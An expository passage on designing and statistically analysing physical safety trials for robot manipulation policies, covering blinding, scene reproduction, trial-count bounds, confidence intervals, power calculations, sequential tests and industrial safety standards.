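Three members of that team watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate above the table for a few seconds, and then set the cup down so that it tipped over. Two called this a failure and the third called it a success. They could have avoided the disagreement by writing down beforehand that the robot had to put the cup back without tipping it over. Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggest that the person who designed the task write the criteria and somebody else do the scoring, because this makes ambiguities easier to spot.

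*Inspect Robots* (2026), a software framework for evaluating robots, defines each task by a scene, an instruction, a scoring rubric, a time budget and a number of trials. A safety trial also needs a written definition of a violation that states which parts of the arm and which objects it covers, how hard a touch has to be to count, and how the tester will detect one. The team should write this definition before the trials, because it will be tempted to excuse its own method if it decides afterwards whether a light brush counts.

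The method of detecting contact also affects the result. People judging from video miss light touches and any contact behind the arm, so they tend to undercount collisions. A force sensor in the wrist can detect a touch by the gripper but not one by the elbow, and it registers the weight of whatever the arm lifts. A sensor under the obstacle avoids both problems, but it detects contact only with that obstacle.

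Kress-Gazit and colleagues used a contact sensor on the arm to check whether a robot touched the table while pushing a bowl. Their rule required the gripper to be above a certain height whenever the sensor registered contact. A rollout with no contact satisfied the rule by a wide margin, so the policy that most often missed the bowl also had the most rollouts with very high scores.

### Reproducing the scene

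Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies, running each one five times from each of five starting scenes. The policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of trials. Both always succeeded from three of the scenes and mostly failed from a fourth, so if one policy had been given more of the easy scenes, it would have looked much better than the other.

The team later reorganized their lab and retested the first policy from four of the scenes. It succeeded in 0 of 8 trials, down from 13 of 20 in those scenes before the reorganization. Something other than the starting positions had probably changed. A team that had tested a base policy before the reorganization and a safety method after it might have blamed the method for the drop.

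In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute ran 1,800 physical trials of large behavior models, which are policies trained on many tasks. To reproduce a scene before each trial, the operator viewed the live camera image overlaid on a picture of the desired scene and moved the objects until the two matched. This worked less well for tall objects, and scenes with liquids, soft objects or food the robot had cut were hard to restore.

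Safety tests often involve tall glasses and full cups, so a tester may need to mark positions on the table and measure the liquid. A motor can repeat a moving obstacle's path and timing more exactly than a person can.

Trials usually replace the person at risk with a dummy or a moving object, so that the arm can safely hit it and each policy can face the same motion. But a dummy favors methods that assume predictable motion, as does the printed face in the PACS feeding trials. A real person moves less predictably, but may move more boldly when they know a safety filter is running, so they should not know which policy is controlling the arm.

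### Choosing baselines and mixing the order

The base policy, run in the same scenes as the safety method, also needs the same safeguards in the robot's controller. In the Toyota trials, the controller handled collision avoidance. *Rho* (2026), a study of adaptable VLAs, describes controllers that enforced limits on the joints, the gripper and the arm's reach. Such safeguards can make a base policy look safer than it is and hide part of what a safety method contributes. Switching them off may be dangerous, so the tester should at least log each time a safeguard intervenes.

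Speed can also distort the comparison, since a slower arm follows its plan more closely and hits things with less force. If a safety method slows the arm, it is worth running the base policy at the same reduced speed as an added baseline.

Barreiros and colleagues ran every policy from one starting scene, in random order, before moving to the next scene. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) used the same design on a pair of Franka arms. Running one policy in the morning and another in the afternoon would mix up the effects of the policies with those of lighting, wear and tired operators.

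*Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) also gave its policies matching initial noise, which removes another source of chance. However, the team tested two of the five policies after the original sessions, using saved layouts. These do not reproduce the earlier lighting or robot state, so comparisons with those two policies are weaker. As a partial check, the team ran all five together on three further layouts.

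Running many trials does not make up for testing policies on different starting scenes. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) contains 2,518 policy rollouts, but the operators used new starting scenes for each policy. Each policy had only about 30 rollouts per task, so some policies may have had easier scenes than others.

The operator and the scorer should not know which policy is running. *Mulligan* (2026) showed the operator only anonymous labels and reshuffled them for every starting scene. With fixed labels, an operator would soon learn that "policy B" is the careful one. Reshuffling can't fully hide a safety method, because an arm that keeps braking in front of a cup is easy to recognize. Contact logs and photographs of the obstacle before and after each trial let the scorer identify violations without watching the arm move.

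Barreiros and colleagues had a second group of people check the scores for about 27% of nearly 2,700 rollouts. The two groups disagreed about success in 2.3% of the checked rollouts and about individual rubric questions 6.25% of the time. An error rate of 2.3% barely matters when one policy succeeds in 40% of trials and another in 80%. But it could easily hide the difference between collision rates of 1% and 2%, so a second person should check every reported collision and a sample of the other trials.

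### When a trial ends early

The Toyota operators ended a trial when the robot succeeded, behaved dangerously, or made no progress for a while. Simulated trials of the same tasks had a fixed time limit, so Barreiros and colleagues recalculated the physical success rates using that limit.

| Task and policy | Success when the operator decided | Success with the simulator's time limit |
|---|---|---|
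| Turn a mug upright, trained on this task only | 84% | 46% |
| Turn a mug upright, fine-tuned large model | 88% | 50% |
| Move a kiwi, trained on this task only | 44% | 20% |
| Move a kiwi, fine-tuned large model | 82% | 70% |

The time limit nearly halved both success rates for the mug. For the kiwi, it widened the gap between the policies from 38 to 50 percentage points. A strict limit penalizes a safety method that slows the arm, and a patient operator gives such a method more time to recover. The tester should set the limit before the trials and record finishing times so readers can apply a different limit.

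Collisions can end trials early too. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a simulated benchmark, lets the rollout continue after a violation, as SafeLIBERO does. On a physical arm, that may be impossible once the cup has broken. Stopping at the first collision still gives the correct share of trials with a collision, but it underestimates the number of collisions and the time spent in violation, especially for the most dangerous policies. An unbreakable cup of the same shape and weight would often allow the trial to continue.

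An emergency stop is harder to interpret because it may prevent the violation that the test is meant to measure. Suppose an arm hits the cup in 2 of 20 trials, and the operator stops it just before a possible collision in 4 others. Without the stops, the collision rate would have been between 10% and 30%. Counting only contacts would give 10%, and a more nervous operator could have made that figure lower. An operator who knows that a filter is running may also trust it and wait longer before stopping the arm, which would make the filter look worse.

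*Rho* counts a safety stop as a failed trial. This rule is sensible for the safe success rate, but it leaves the collision rate uncertain because the arm might not have hit the obstacle if it had continued. Testers should report the stops separately and give the collision rate as a range, with the low end counting no stops as collisions and the high end counting all of them. They can often narrow the range by saving the action chunk the arm was executing and calculating whether the rest of it would have hit the obstacle.

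The log should also distinguish stops by the operator, the robot's controller and the safety method. *Inspect Robots* lets models end a trial by refusing an unsafe task. The log should count these refusals separately, not as stalls.

### Counting failures in the pancake test

Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested three policies that used two arms to flip a pancake and serve it on a plate. The evaluator answered a list of yes-or-no questions for every trial.

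| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 18 | 17 | 23 |
| Flipped the pancake | 18 | 16 | 23 |
| Picked up the pancake | 15 | 12 | 5 |
| Finished the task | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Collided with anything | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Policy C finished only 17% of its trials but flipped the pancake every time, so its developers know to work on picking the pancake up. Its record of no collisions is less impressive than policy A's because it rarely got as far as carrying the pancake to the plate, and so had fewer chances to hit something there.

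The totals also don't show whether policy B completed the task in the trials that had collisions, so it had between 9 and 11 safe successes in 17 trials.

Policies with similar success rates can fail in different ways. In another test by the same team, two policies put an energy bar on a tray in 13 and 14 of 20 trials, respectively. In six of its seven failures, the first policy failed to grasp the bar or dropped it too early. The second policy always picked up the bar, but in its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. If the bar were a knife, these failures would carry different risks. The team's success criterion ignored collisions with other objects, so these rates don't measure how often the policies completed the task safely.

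### PhAIL's survey and its own trials

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 that tested VLAs and similar policies on physical robots. The papers typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none reported confidence intervals or paired statistical tests. The survey covers prominent models, such as OpenVLA and π0, and is not a random sample. It lists the Toyota study separately as an exception, with 50 physical trials per condition. Safety studies have run similarly few trials, such as 10 per layout for CS-Pi, 20 per starting position for LatentCBF and 30 per condition for PACS.

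In the PhAIL benchmark, a Franka arm moves spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. Arkhangelskiy fine-tuned four policies on the same 449 demonstrations and ran 599 trials. Software chose the next policy at random. The operator did not know which policy it was and could intervene only by triggering a safety stop. People also steered the same arm through the task 396 times, which provided a reference for how fast the hardware could work.

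The main score is the average time a person needed per item divided by the average time the policy needed. If the policy lost an item or a safety stop interrupted the policy, that item counted as never finished. In the table, "same side" means the camera and the destination bin were on the same side of the workspace. When they were on opposite sides, the other bin partly blocked the camera's view.

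| Policy | Speed relative to a person | Completion, same side | Completion, opposite sides | Trials with a safety stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 13.8% | 51.1% | 45.0% | 4.2% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 13.3% | 57.8% | 35.6% | 4.2% |
| ACT | 10.5% | 35.6% | 31.6% | 2.0% |
| SmolVLA | 6.4% | 12.1% | 9.5% | 18.6% |

Even the best policies took about seven times as long as a person. The test could not distinguish π0.5 from GR00T, even with at least 32 trials per object for each. The position of the camera and bin affected the results more than the choice between these two policies did, and even reversed their ranking. PhAIL balanced the layouts across policies, so this did not distort the main comparison. But a team that tested one policy with the bin on the left and another with it on the right could easily have picked the wrong winner.

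The choice of score also changed the ranking. ACT ranked third by the main score but first when Arkhangelskiy calculated how often each policy would finish an item faster than a person. It was quick on some items and slow on others.

The safety-stop rates are less certain than they appear in the table, because a separate breakdown of failures in *PhAIL* gives different rates for the same four policies (4.5%, 2.9%, 0% and 12.2%). SmolVLA has the highest rate and ACT the lowest in both versions, so that part of the ranking is probably correct. ACT's low rate does not show that it was the most careful policy, because it also lost the largest share of items outside the workspace (5.7%). Safety stops also depend on what the operator expected to happen, so they are a poor substitute for measuring contact.

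PhAIL's blinding was also incomplete. One person reviewed videos of about 42% of the trials and could recognize policies by how they moved. This review only set each item's finish time. The success counts came from the operator, who did not know which policy was running, so any bias from the review is probably small.

### D-SafeMPC on a slow arm

Sayar and colleagues developed D-SafeMPC to plan paths around obstacles that were absent from the training data. It combines barrier-function guidance with a model predictive controller and generates each path in 20 denoising steps. Guidance begins after the first few steps and includes a second function that pulls the path toward the goal. The controller corrects the path only in the last ten steps. The planner receives the future positions of moving obstacles, but a robot working near people would have to predict them.

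In simulation, D-SafeMPC reached the goal safely in 100%, 87.5% and 92.5% of runs in the three settings with moving obstacles, more often than any other planner tested. With stationary obstacles, it did so in only 80% of runs, compared with 90% for a version of an older planner called DPCC. Sayar and colleagues state that each planner had 20 runs per setting, but 87.5% of 20 is 17.5 runs. Rates of 87.5% and 92.5% would be possible with 40 runs.

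In the physical test of D-SafeMPC, a Franka arm moved past stationary cylinders. Stationary obstacles were the one setting in which D-SafeMPC had no advantage in simulation. The team also scaled the robot's motion limits to 5% to reduce errors in following the path. That is a reasonable precaution for a first trial, but it removes much of what a physical test can show, such as the lag between command and motion that appeared in the CS-Pi trials.

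Sayar and colleagues ran both D-SafeMPC and DPCC on the physical arm, but they report no trial count or success rate for either. (The AEGIS team likewise published its physical tests as video without counts.) The Sayar experiment shows that a planner trained in simulation can guide a physical arm past obstacles at low speed, but it does not support the broader claim that it also showed improved safety and success over the baselines. To test that claim, Sayar and colleagues would need to interleave repeated runs of both planners at the intended working speed, with at least one moving obstacle.

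### SafeDiff and the forces on a door

A door handle can move only along an arc. If a robot pulls it in a slightly different direction, part of the force strains the door and the arm instead of opening the door. *Ensuring Force Safety in Vision-Guided Robotic Manipulation via Implicit Tactile Calibration* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2024) calls this part the harmful force. The paper's diffusion model, SafeDiff, plans the gripper's next positions from a camera image and the robot's current state, then adjusts the plan using the measured force. It learns this adjustment from demonstrations and has no mechanism that guarantees a force limit.

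The physical tests used a KUKA arm and three doors, one of which appeared in the training data. Each test had ten attempts. The baseline was an earlier model that combines several kinds of sensor data. In some tests, a person disturbed the arm while it was opening the door. The table shows the tests in which both models learned from the same 110 physical demonstrations.

| Test | Average harmful force, baseline → SafeDiff | Maximum harmful force, baseline → SafeDiff |
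|---|---|---|
| Training door | 9.0 N → 4.7 N | 21.8 N → 16.8 N |
| New doors | 10.8 N → 6.6 N | 23.9 N → 17.3 N |
| Training door, with disturbance | 18.8 N → 6.3 N | 31.9 N → 28.1 N |

SafeDiff reduced the average force in every test. Under disturbance, it cut the average by two-thirds but the maximum by only 12%, and a short peak may break a handle. A person applied the disturbances, so they could have differed between the two models. A motor that pushed the arm the same way each time would make the comparison fairer.

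Wei and colleagues report a 100% success rate in every physical test, which conflicts with their own definition of success. They defined a successful attempt as one in which the door opened by more than 30° and the force stayed below 20 newtons, but four of the maximum forces in their table are above 20 newtons. Whether these figures are the highest peak in any attempt or the average of each attempt's peak, at least one attempt must have exceeded the limit. The 100% may mean only that the door always opened. The force measurements are still useful, but the success rates don't show how often the robot opened the door safely.

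Another of their measures can also miss peaks in force, because it counts a successful attempt as safe if the force is below a threshold at 95% or more of the planned positions. With a threshold of 15 newtons, the baseline scored 100% on the training door even though its maximum force was 21.8 newtons.

By design, only the door and the robot were at risk, and the 20-newton limit is an assumption about when they would be damaged. It does not account for a person standing behind the door. The force readings came from the robot's internal sensors, which also supplied SafeDiff's input. An error in those sensors could therefore mislead the policy and hide the resulting force from the tester. A separate sensor in the door handle would avoid this.

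The physical test included friction forces. The simulator did not report them, so Wei and colleagues had to change the shape of the simulated handle to get usable readings. The team also dropped the strictest simulated threshold, 5 newtons, from the physical tests because of sensor noise.

In simulation, SafeDiff opened 81% of new doors within the force limit when it used force readings and 51% when it used only vision. This comparison best isolates the effect of force feedback, but the team did not repeat the vision-only test on the KUKA arm. The lower forces there could therefore also come from other differences between SafeDiff and the baseline.

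## Working out what the trial counts support

A typical physical test runs 10 to 50 trials per condition, which is enough to establish some claims and far too few for others. A reader can tell which with a few short calculations, all of which assume that the trials are independent draws from the situations the claim covers.

### No violations in 30 rollouts

Römer and colleagues recorded no violations with PACS in 120 hardware rollouts, 30 for each of four combinations of task and policy. Suppose the robot really breaks its constraint in a share p of rollouts. The chance of n clean rollouts in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest violation rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

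upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a robot completes 30 rollouts without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on its violation rate is 9.5%. A robot with a higher violation rate would produce 30 clean rollouts less than 5% of the time. For n clean rollouts, 3/n is a good approximation of the bound when n is more than about 20.

| Rollouts, all clean | Example | Upper bound on the violation rate |
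|---|---|---|
| 10 | | 25.9% |
| 20 | LatentCBF, one starting position | 13.9% |
| 30 | PACS, one task and policy | 9.5% |
| 60 | LatentCBF, all starting positions | 4.9% |
| 120 | PACS, all tasks and policies | 2.5% |
| 299 | | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | | 0.1% |

The 2.5% for PACS applies to the average over the four combinations. If the true rate were 9% in the feeding task and zero elsewhere, the average would still be below 2.5%. The 9.5% is therefore the relevant figure for someone who wants to use the robot only for feeding.

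The absence of violations with the filter is still overwhelming evidence that it helped, because every rollout without the filter had at least one. Showing that a method reduces frequent violations takes far fewer trials than showing that the remaining ones are rare.

Testers can easily invalidate the calculation by excusing a violation. If one of the 120 rollouts had contained a violation, the bound would have been 3.9%. A team that left it out as a sensor glitch would report about 2.5%.

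Restarting the count makes the result even less reliable. A team might fix something after each collision, start again from zero and stop once it has 30 clean rollouts in a row. Even if the fixes do nothing and the robot breaks its constraint in 5% of rollouts, the team will need only about 73 rollouts on average to get there. The bound is valid only if the team chose the number of rollouts in advance and reports all of them.

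### The Wilson interval

A reader needs both a lower and an upper limit for a success rate. The familiar formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly for small samples. After 0 successes in 10 trials, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%.

The Wilson interval avoids this by testing every possible true rate p. It keeps those for which the observed rate p̂ is no more than 1.96 standard errors away, using the standard error that p itself would produce:

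|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Solving for p gives the two ends of the interval, with z = 1.96:

[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

On the real Franka arm, CS-Pi succeeded safely in 11 of 20 trials, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 74%. Projection had 8 successes in 20 trials, which gives a plausible range of 22% to 61%.

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists the Wilson intervals for every possible result of ten trials. Zero successes give 0% to 28%, five give 24% to 76%, and ten give 72% to 100%. Ten successes in ten trials are therefore compatible with a policy that fails more than a quarter of the time. Each trial was a complete attempt to generate and train a policy, and they tested each trained policy in 20 episodes. They correctly used the 10 trials as the sample size, rather than the 200 episodes, because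 their claim was about how often the whole procedure works.

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many trials. *PhAIL* calculates that an interval of ±5 percentage points needs about 380 trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands and how researchers test them, recommends about 100 physical rollouts for each rate a study reports, which gives an interval no wider than ±10 points.

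### One CS-Pi claim that stands and one that does not

The intervals for CS-Pi and projection overlap widely, but overlap is not a reliable test of whether two rates differ. Fisher's exact test compares the counts directly. The two methods had 19 successes in 40 trials, split 11 to 8. If the choice of method made no difference, those successes would fall at random into two groups of 20. The most even split, 10 to 9, would happen 47% of the time, so a split at least as uneven as 11 to 8 would happen 53% of the time, which gives a p-value of 0.53. The trials provide almost no evidence that CS-Pi is better than projection on the real arm.

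The same test gives very different results for the other methods.

| Compared with CS-Pi's 11 of 20 | Safe successes out of 20 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | 8 | 0.53 |
| Guidance | 5 | 0.11 |
| Trust Sampling | 4 | 0.048 |
| Base policy | 2 | 0.006 |

The trial counts support the claim that CS-Pi is safer and more successful than the base policy. The p-value for the comparison with Trust Sampling is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, even though the two Wilson intervals (34% to 74% and 8% to 42%) overlap. But four comparisons give four chances of a false alarm, so the Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by four, to 0.0125. Only the comparison with the base policy has a p-value below the corrected threshold.

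Only CS-Pi clearly beat the base policy. Projection's 8 successes against the base policy's 2 give a p-value of 0.06. These results don't show that CS-Pi is better than projection, since comparing the two directly gives a p-value of 0.53.

Bhattacharya and colleagues acknowledge that their hardware samples are small, but point out that CS-Pi led in both layouts. In the second, it led projection by only one success. The simulated shelf test is much better evidence for the same comparison. CS-Pi succeeded in 122 of 150 tasks and projection in 83, which gives a p-value below 0.00001. It is reasonable to believe that CS-Pi beats projection on tasks like the shelf test, but its advantage on hardware is unknown.

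Instead of a p-value, some teams report the probability that one policy is better. They start by treating every success rate as equally likely, then update on the results. After k successes in n trials, the updated distribution for the success rate is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1). For CS-Pi and projection on the real arm, this gives an 18% chance that projection is better. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a similar example, in which an 18-point lead after 20 trials per policy leaves more than a 10% chance that the leading policy is worse.

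### When a safety method seems to cost nothing

Safety studies often claim that a method leaves task success unchanged. Römer and colleagues aimed to show that success with PACS stays within 5% of the unsafe policy's. On hardware, 96 of 120 rollouts succeeded with the filter and 95 of 120 without it. The claim is true of those 240 rollouts, but the underlying success rates may not be that close.

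The interval for the difference between two rates is approximately

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

The observed difference is 0.8 points and the margin is 10.2, so the interval runs from a loss of 9.4 points to a gain of 11.0. For a single task with 30 rollouts per condition and success near 80%, the margin would be about 20 points.

A high p-value would not show that two rates are nearly equal either, because it means only that the test did not detect a difference, the usual result when there are too few trials. To show near-equality, a team has to choose a margin in advance and then show that the confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside it. The usual equivalence test uses a 90% interval because it consists of two one-sided tests at 5% each. For PACS, the 90% interval runs from −7.7 to +9.4 points, so it does not fit inside a margin of ±5 points.

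If both true success rates were 80%, a team would need about 1,100 rollouts per condition for an 80% chance of showing that the rates are within 5 points of each other. A team that only wants to rule out a loss of more than 5 points would need about 800. The existing trials support a weaker claim, that PACS probably lowers the success rate by no more than 8 points on average in these tasks. That may be enough for someone buying a method that eliminates frequent violations.

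### How many trials a comparison needs

Before a test, the tester has to decide how small a difference it should be able to detect. The usual convention accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, called the power. For true success rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the number of trials per policy is

n = [ 1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

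For 60% and 70%, the numerator is (1.322 + 0.565)², or 3.56, and the denominator is 0.01. The test therefore needs about 356 trials per policy, as Gao and colleagues also report.

| True rates | Trials needed per policy |
|---|---|
| 10% and 55% (like the base policy and CS-Pi on the Franka) | about 16 |
| 40% and 55% (like projection and CS-Pi on the Franka) | about 173 |
| 60% and 70% | about 356 |
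| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |

The formula is approximate, and Fisher's test needs a few more trials than it gives when samples are small. CS-Pi's 20 trials per method were probably enough to detect an improvement over the base policy, but they had well under a one-in-five chance of detecting a 15-point lead over projection. The last row is the most discouraging for safety testing, because it takes more than 2,000 trials to show that a method halves the collision rate from 2% to 1%.

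*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark for general-purpose policies, recommends at least 100 episodes per task to resolve differences below 10 percentage points. By this calculation, that is too few, because with 100 episodes per policy and success near 50%, the margin on a difference is still about 14 percentage points.

Pairing the trials, by running both policies from the same starting scenes, can reduce the number needed. McNemar's test then checks whether the scenes where only one policy succeeds favor either policy. Arkhangelskiy estimates that detecting a 5-point difference this way takes from 600 pairs, if the policies have different outcomes in about a fifth of scenes, to 1,500, if they differ in almost half. Without pairing, detecting a 5-point difference when success rates are near 50% would take nearly 1,600 trials per policy.

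### Stopping when the result looks good

Few teams can run 356 physical trials per policy, so it is natural to check the results along the way. Testing after every few trials and stopping as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05 raises the false alarm rate, because each test could produce a false alarm by chance. In the standard large-sample case, testing at five evenly spaced points raises the rate from 5% to about 14%. Adding ten more trials because the first result was "almost significant" also raises it, for the same reason.

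A sequential test allows for repeated looks from the start. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, propose one called STEP, for trials that either succeed or fail:

1. The tester chooses a false alarm limit, such as 5%, and the largest number of trials per policy they are willing to run, such as 50.
2. STEP spreads the 5% evenly over the 50 possible stopping points, so it may spend 0.1% at each.
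3. Before the trials, software calculates how likely each pair of success counts would be if the policies were equally good. It marks as many lopsided pairs as it can as stopping points without exceeding the risk allowed so far. After 20 trials of each policy, that is 2%.
4. The tester runs one trial of each policy, looks up the two success counts, and either stops or continues. If the maximum arrives first, the result is "undecided".

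In a towel-folding test on physical arms, a briefly trained policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and a fully trained one in 92%. STEP would have reached a decision after 19 trials of each. The preset maximum had little effect, since STEP would have stopped after 23 trials even with a maximum of 500. When the task was putting a carrot on a plate, the success rates were 59% and 68% after 100 trials, and STEP had not reached a decision. Snyder and colleagues estimate that deciding on a difference of that size would require a maximum of about 500 trials per policy. They report that STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

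Graded scores can speed up a decision because they contain more information than success or failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduce N-SCORE, which works with any score between 0 and 1. It keeps a running total of evidence, X, that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, it updates

X ← X × (1 + ξ·(r_new − r_old))

where r_new and r_old are the two policies' scores and ξ, between 0 and 1, sets how boldly to bet on the new policy. The software may adjust ξ as it goes, but only from earlier pairs. When X reaches 1 divided by the false alarm limit, which is 20 for a limit of 5%, the tester stops and concludes that the new policy is better.

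Suppose the new policy scores 0.8 and the old one 0.4 in every pair. With ξ = 0.5, each pair multiplies X by 1.2, and X passes 20 after 17 pairs. If the new policy is no better, X does not grow on average, no matter how often the tester looks. X then has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, just as a gambler who starts with one dollar in a fair game has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars.

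The 5% is the chance that the test finds the new policy better when it is no better. The theorem in *Beyond Binary Success* is worded as if the 5% were the chance that a particular positive result is false, which is a different quantity. If most of the ideas a lab tests do not work, more than 5% of its positive results can be false.

Snyder and colleagues applied the tests to recorded trials from the Toyota study, which used five simulated and five physical tasks to compare a pretrained policy with one trained from scratch. The counts in the table include the trials of both policies. If a test reached no decision on a task, all of that task's trials are counted.

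| | Fixed number of trials | STEP, success or failure | N-SCORE, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Physical robots | 500 | 376 | 286 |

The reported saving of up to 70% compared with a fixed number of trials comes from simulation. On the physical robots, N-SCORE saved 43%. Compared with STEP, it saved 53% in simulation and 24% on the physical robots.

Part of this gain comes from testing an easier claim. On the physical apple-cutting task, N-SCORE used partial credit and reached a decision after 29 pairs, while STEP used only success or failure and had not reached one after all 50. The trials show that the pretrained policy made more progress on average, but they don't show that it finished more often. For safety, the graded score could be the severity of the worst violation, which Fan and colleagues already scale from 0 to 1. But if both policies usually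 score zero, most pairs leave X unchanged, so N-SCORE would still be slow to compare rare violations.

Early stopping causes two further problems. The difference observed at the moment of stopping tends to exaggerate the true difference, because a lucky streak often triggers the stop. A team that stops early on task success will also have little evidence about safety. In another test, STEP needed only 8 trials per condition to detect a drop in success caused by unfamiliar objects. Even if none of the 8 trials in a condition had a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate would be 31%. A safety test should therefore have a minimum number of rollouts, based on the violation bound it needs, even if the comparison of success rates ends sooner.

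### Three million hours

Industrial safety standards specify failure rates far lower than any of these trials could confirm. ISO 13849-1 covers the parts of a machine's control system that perform safety functions, such as stopping an arm when somebody opens a gate. It grades them from a to e by their average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. (Older editions call this a probability, but the change is not technical, according to DGUV, Germany's accident insurance association.) Level a allows between 1 failure in 100,000 hours and 1 in 10,000, according to IDEC, a maker of safety components. Level e, the strictest, allows between 1 in 100 million hours and 1 in 10 million, according to Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*. Level d, the next strictest, requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

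Industrial robots used to be generally required to meet level d and "category 3", a design in which no single fault disables the safety function. IBF Solutions, a machine safety company, explains that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 largely replaces this rule with separate levels for each safety function, listed in an informative annex. According to KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, category 3 is also no longer compulsory if the failure rate is low enough.

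The formula for zero violations also applies to running time. After T hours without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/T per hour. Showing a rate below one per million hours would therefore take 3 million hours without a failure, or about 342 years. A hundred arms running day and night would need nearly three and a half years. If a rollout lasts half a minute, the test would take 360 million rollouts. Successful sorting rollouts with PACS lasted 33 seconds on average. If all 120 PACS rollouts took about that long, they total 1.1 hours, which gives an upper bound of 2.8 violations per hour.

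The comparison is inexact because a dangerous failure under ISO 13849-1 means that a safety function has stopped working, not that a collision has occurred. The failure causes harm only if the function is needed before somebody notices. A generative policy that often heads toward a person needs its safety function often, so how often the robot hurts someone depends on the policy's behavior as well as the standard's failure rate.

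Engineers establish level d by calculating the failure rate from the reliability of the components, the redundancy in the design and the share of faults that automatic checks detect, rather than by running machines for 3 million hours. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) is a detailed guide to applying the standard. The calculation suits relays and sensors, which fail at known rates, but not a neural network whose errors depend on the camera image. Even with no faulty part, the network can make the same error every time the same scene appears, and a second copy of the network would make it too.

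In practice, this means the policy itself should not be the safety function. A filter like PACS has a better chance of meeting such a standard because its checks follow explicit rules, so engineers can verify the software and rate the equipment it runs on. A learned filter like LatentCBF has much the same problem as the policy.

### What trials add to a proof

Supporters of provable methods can reply that most of these calculations are irrelevant. The guarantee for PACS follows from geometry and the laws of motion, not from the 120 rollouts, and it covers every path the policy could generate, including untested ones. If its assumptions hold, the violation rate is zero, and more clean rollouts would not strengthen the guarantee.

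This reply is correct, and it is the strongest reason to prefer a proof to a good test record. But the proof applies to a real robot only while its assumptions about errors, delays and speeds hold. The robot using the AEGIS filter still had collisions because it was in situations that the filter's theorem does not cover.

Trials of a method with a safety proof should therefore test the proof's assumptions, and the same formulas apply. If a tester records the arm's tracking error in 120 rollouts and it never exceeds the assumed limit, it could still exceed that limit in as many as 2.5% of such rollouts. With the proof, testers can check measurement errors, delays and speeds instead of looking for collisions, which makes more efficient use of trials.

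A tester can check each assumption separately, without running the policy or putting a person at risk. An arm can run 1,000 varied motions overnight while a second tracking system measures its error. If the error never exceeds the limit, the upper bound on the share of motions that would exceed it is 0.3%. The result remains useful when the team replaces the policy, if the new policy's motions stay within the tested range of speeds and postures.

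Measured errors also contain more information than a count of violations. Suppose the assumed limit is 10 mm and no error in 1,000 motions exceeds it. The limit is much more credible if the largest error is 3 mm than if it is 9.8 mm. A report should therefore give the largest error and the distribution of errors, not just whether the limit held. The thousands of readings within one motion are not separate trials, because neighboring readings are nearly identical.

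Breaking an assumption does not always cause harm, because PACS deliberately computes regions larger than necessary. A hand that briefly moves faster than the assumed 1.6 meters per second will usually not reach the arm. If the software correctly implements the proof, the share of rollouts with a broken assumption is an upper limit on the share with a violation.

Testing that last condition requires complete trials of the robot, including some designed to make it fail. A tester can delay a sensor signal or move a dummy hand at the highest permitted speed. A violation while all the measured quantities are within their limits would mean that the software has a bug or the proof depends on an unstated assumption. One such violation is enough to show this, so no sample size calculation is needed.

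## Testing a claim that safety carries over to new settings

"Safe in new settings" can refer to at least seven kinds of change:

- a new starting position, from which the arm may have to pass the cup on its other side
- a new layout, with the cup on the policy's preferred route instead of beside it
- a new object, such as a clear glass that the camera barely registers
- a new constraint, such as keeping a full cup level as well as not hitting anything
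- a new person, who may reach faster or less predictably
- a new robot, which may brake more slowly or follow its commands less closely
- a new laboratory, with different cameras, lighting and operators

Passing a test of one kind is little evidence that a policy would pass the others. When several things change at once, it is also hard to tell which one affected the result. SafeDiffuser's safe success rate fell from 100% for a point in a plane to 13.3% for an arm at a shelf, but the robot, the task and the obstacles were all different. A report should therefore state the kind of change and how many different examples of it the test included, counting sixty rollouts with one unfamiliar glass as a test of one new object.

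### What 60 rollouts from three starting conditions are worth

Repeated rollouts in the same setting tend to end the same way, so each one adds less information than a rollout in a new setting. How much less depends on ρ, the correlation between the outcomes of two rollouts in the same setting. This correlation is 0 if the setting makes no difference to the outcome and 1 if every rollout in a setting ends the same way.

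Suppose a test has n rollouts in total, with m in each setting, and each outcome has variance σ². If all the rollouts were independent, the variance of their sum would be nσ². But each rollout shares its setting with m − 1 others, which adds n(m − 1)ρσ². Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the average:

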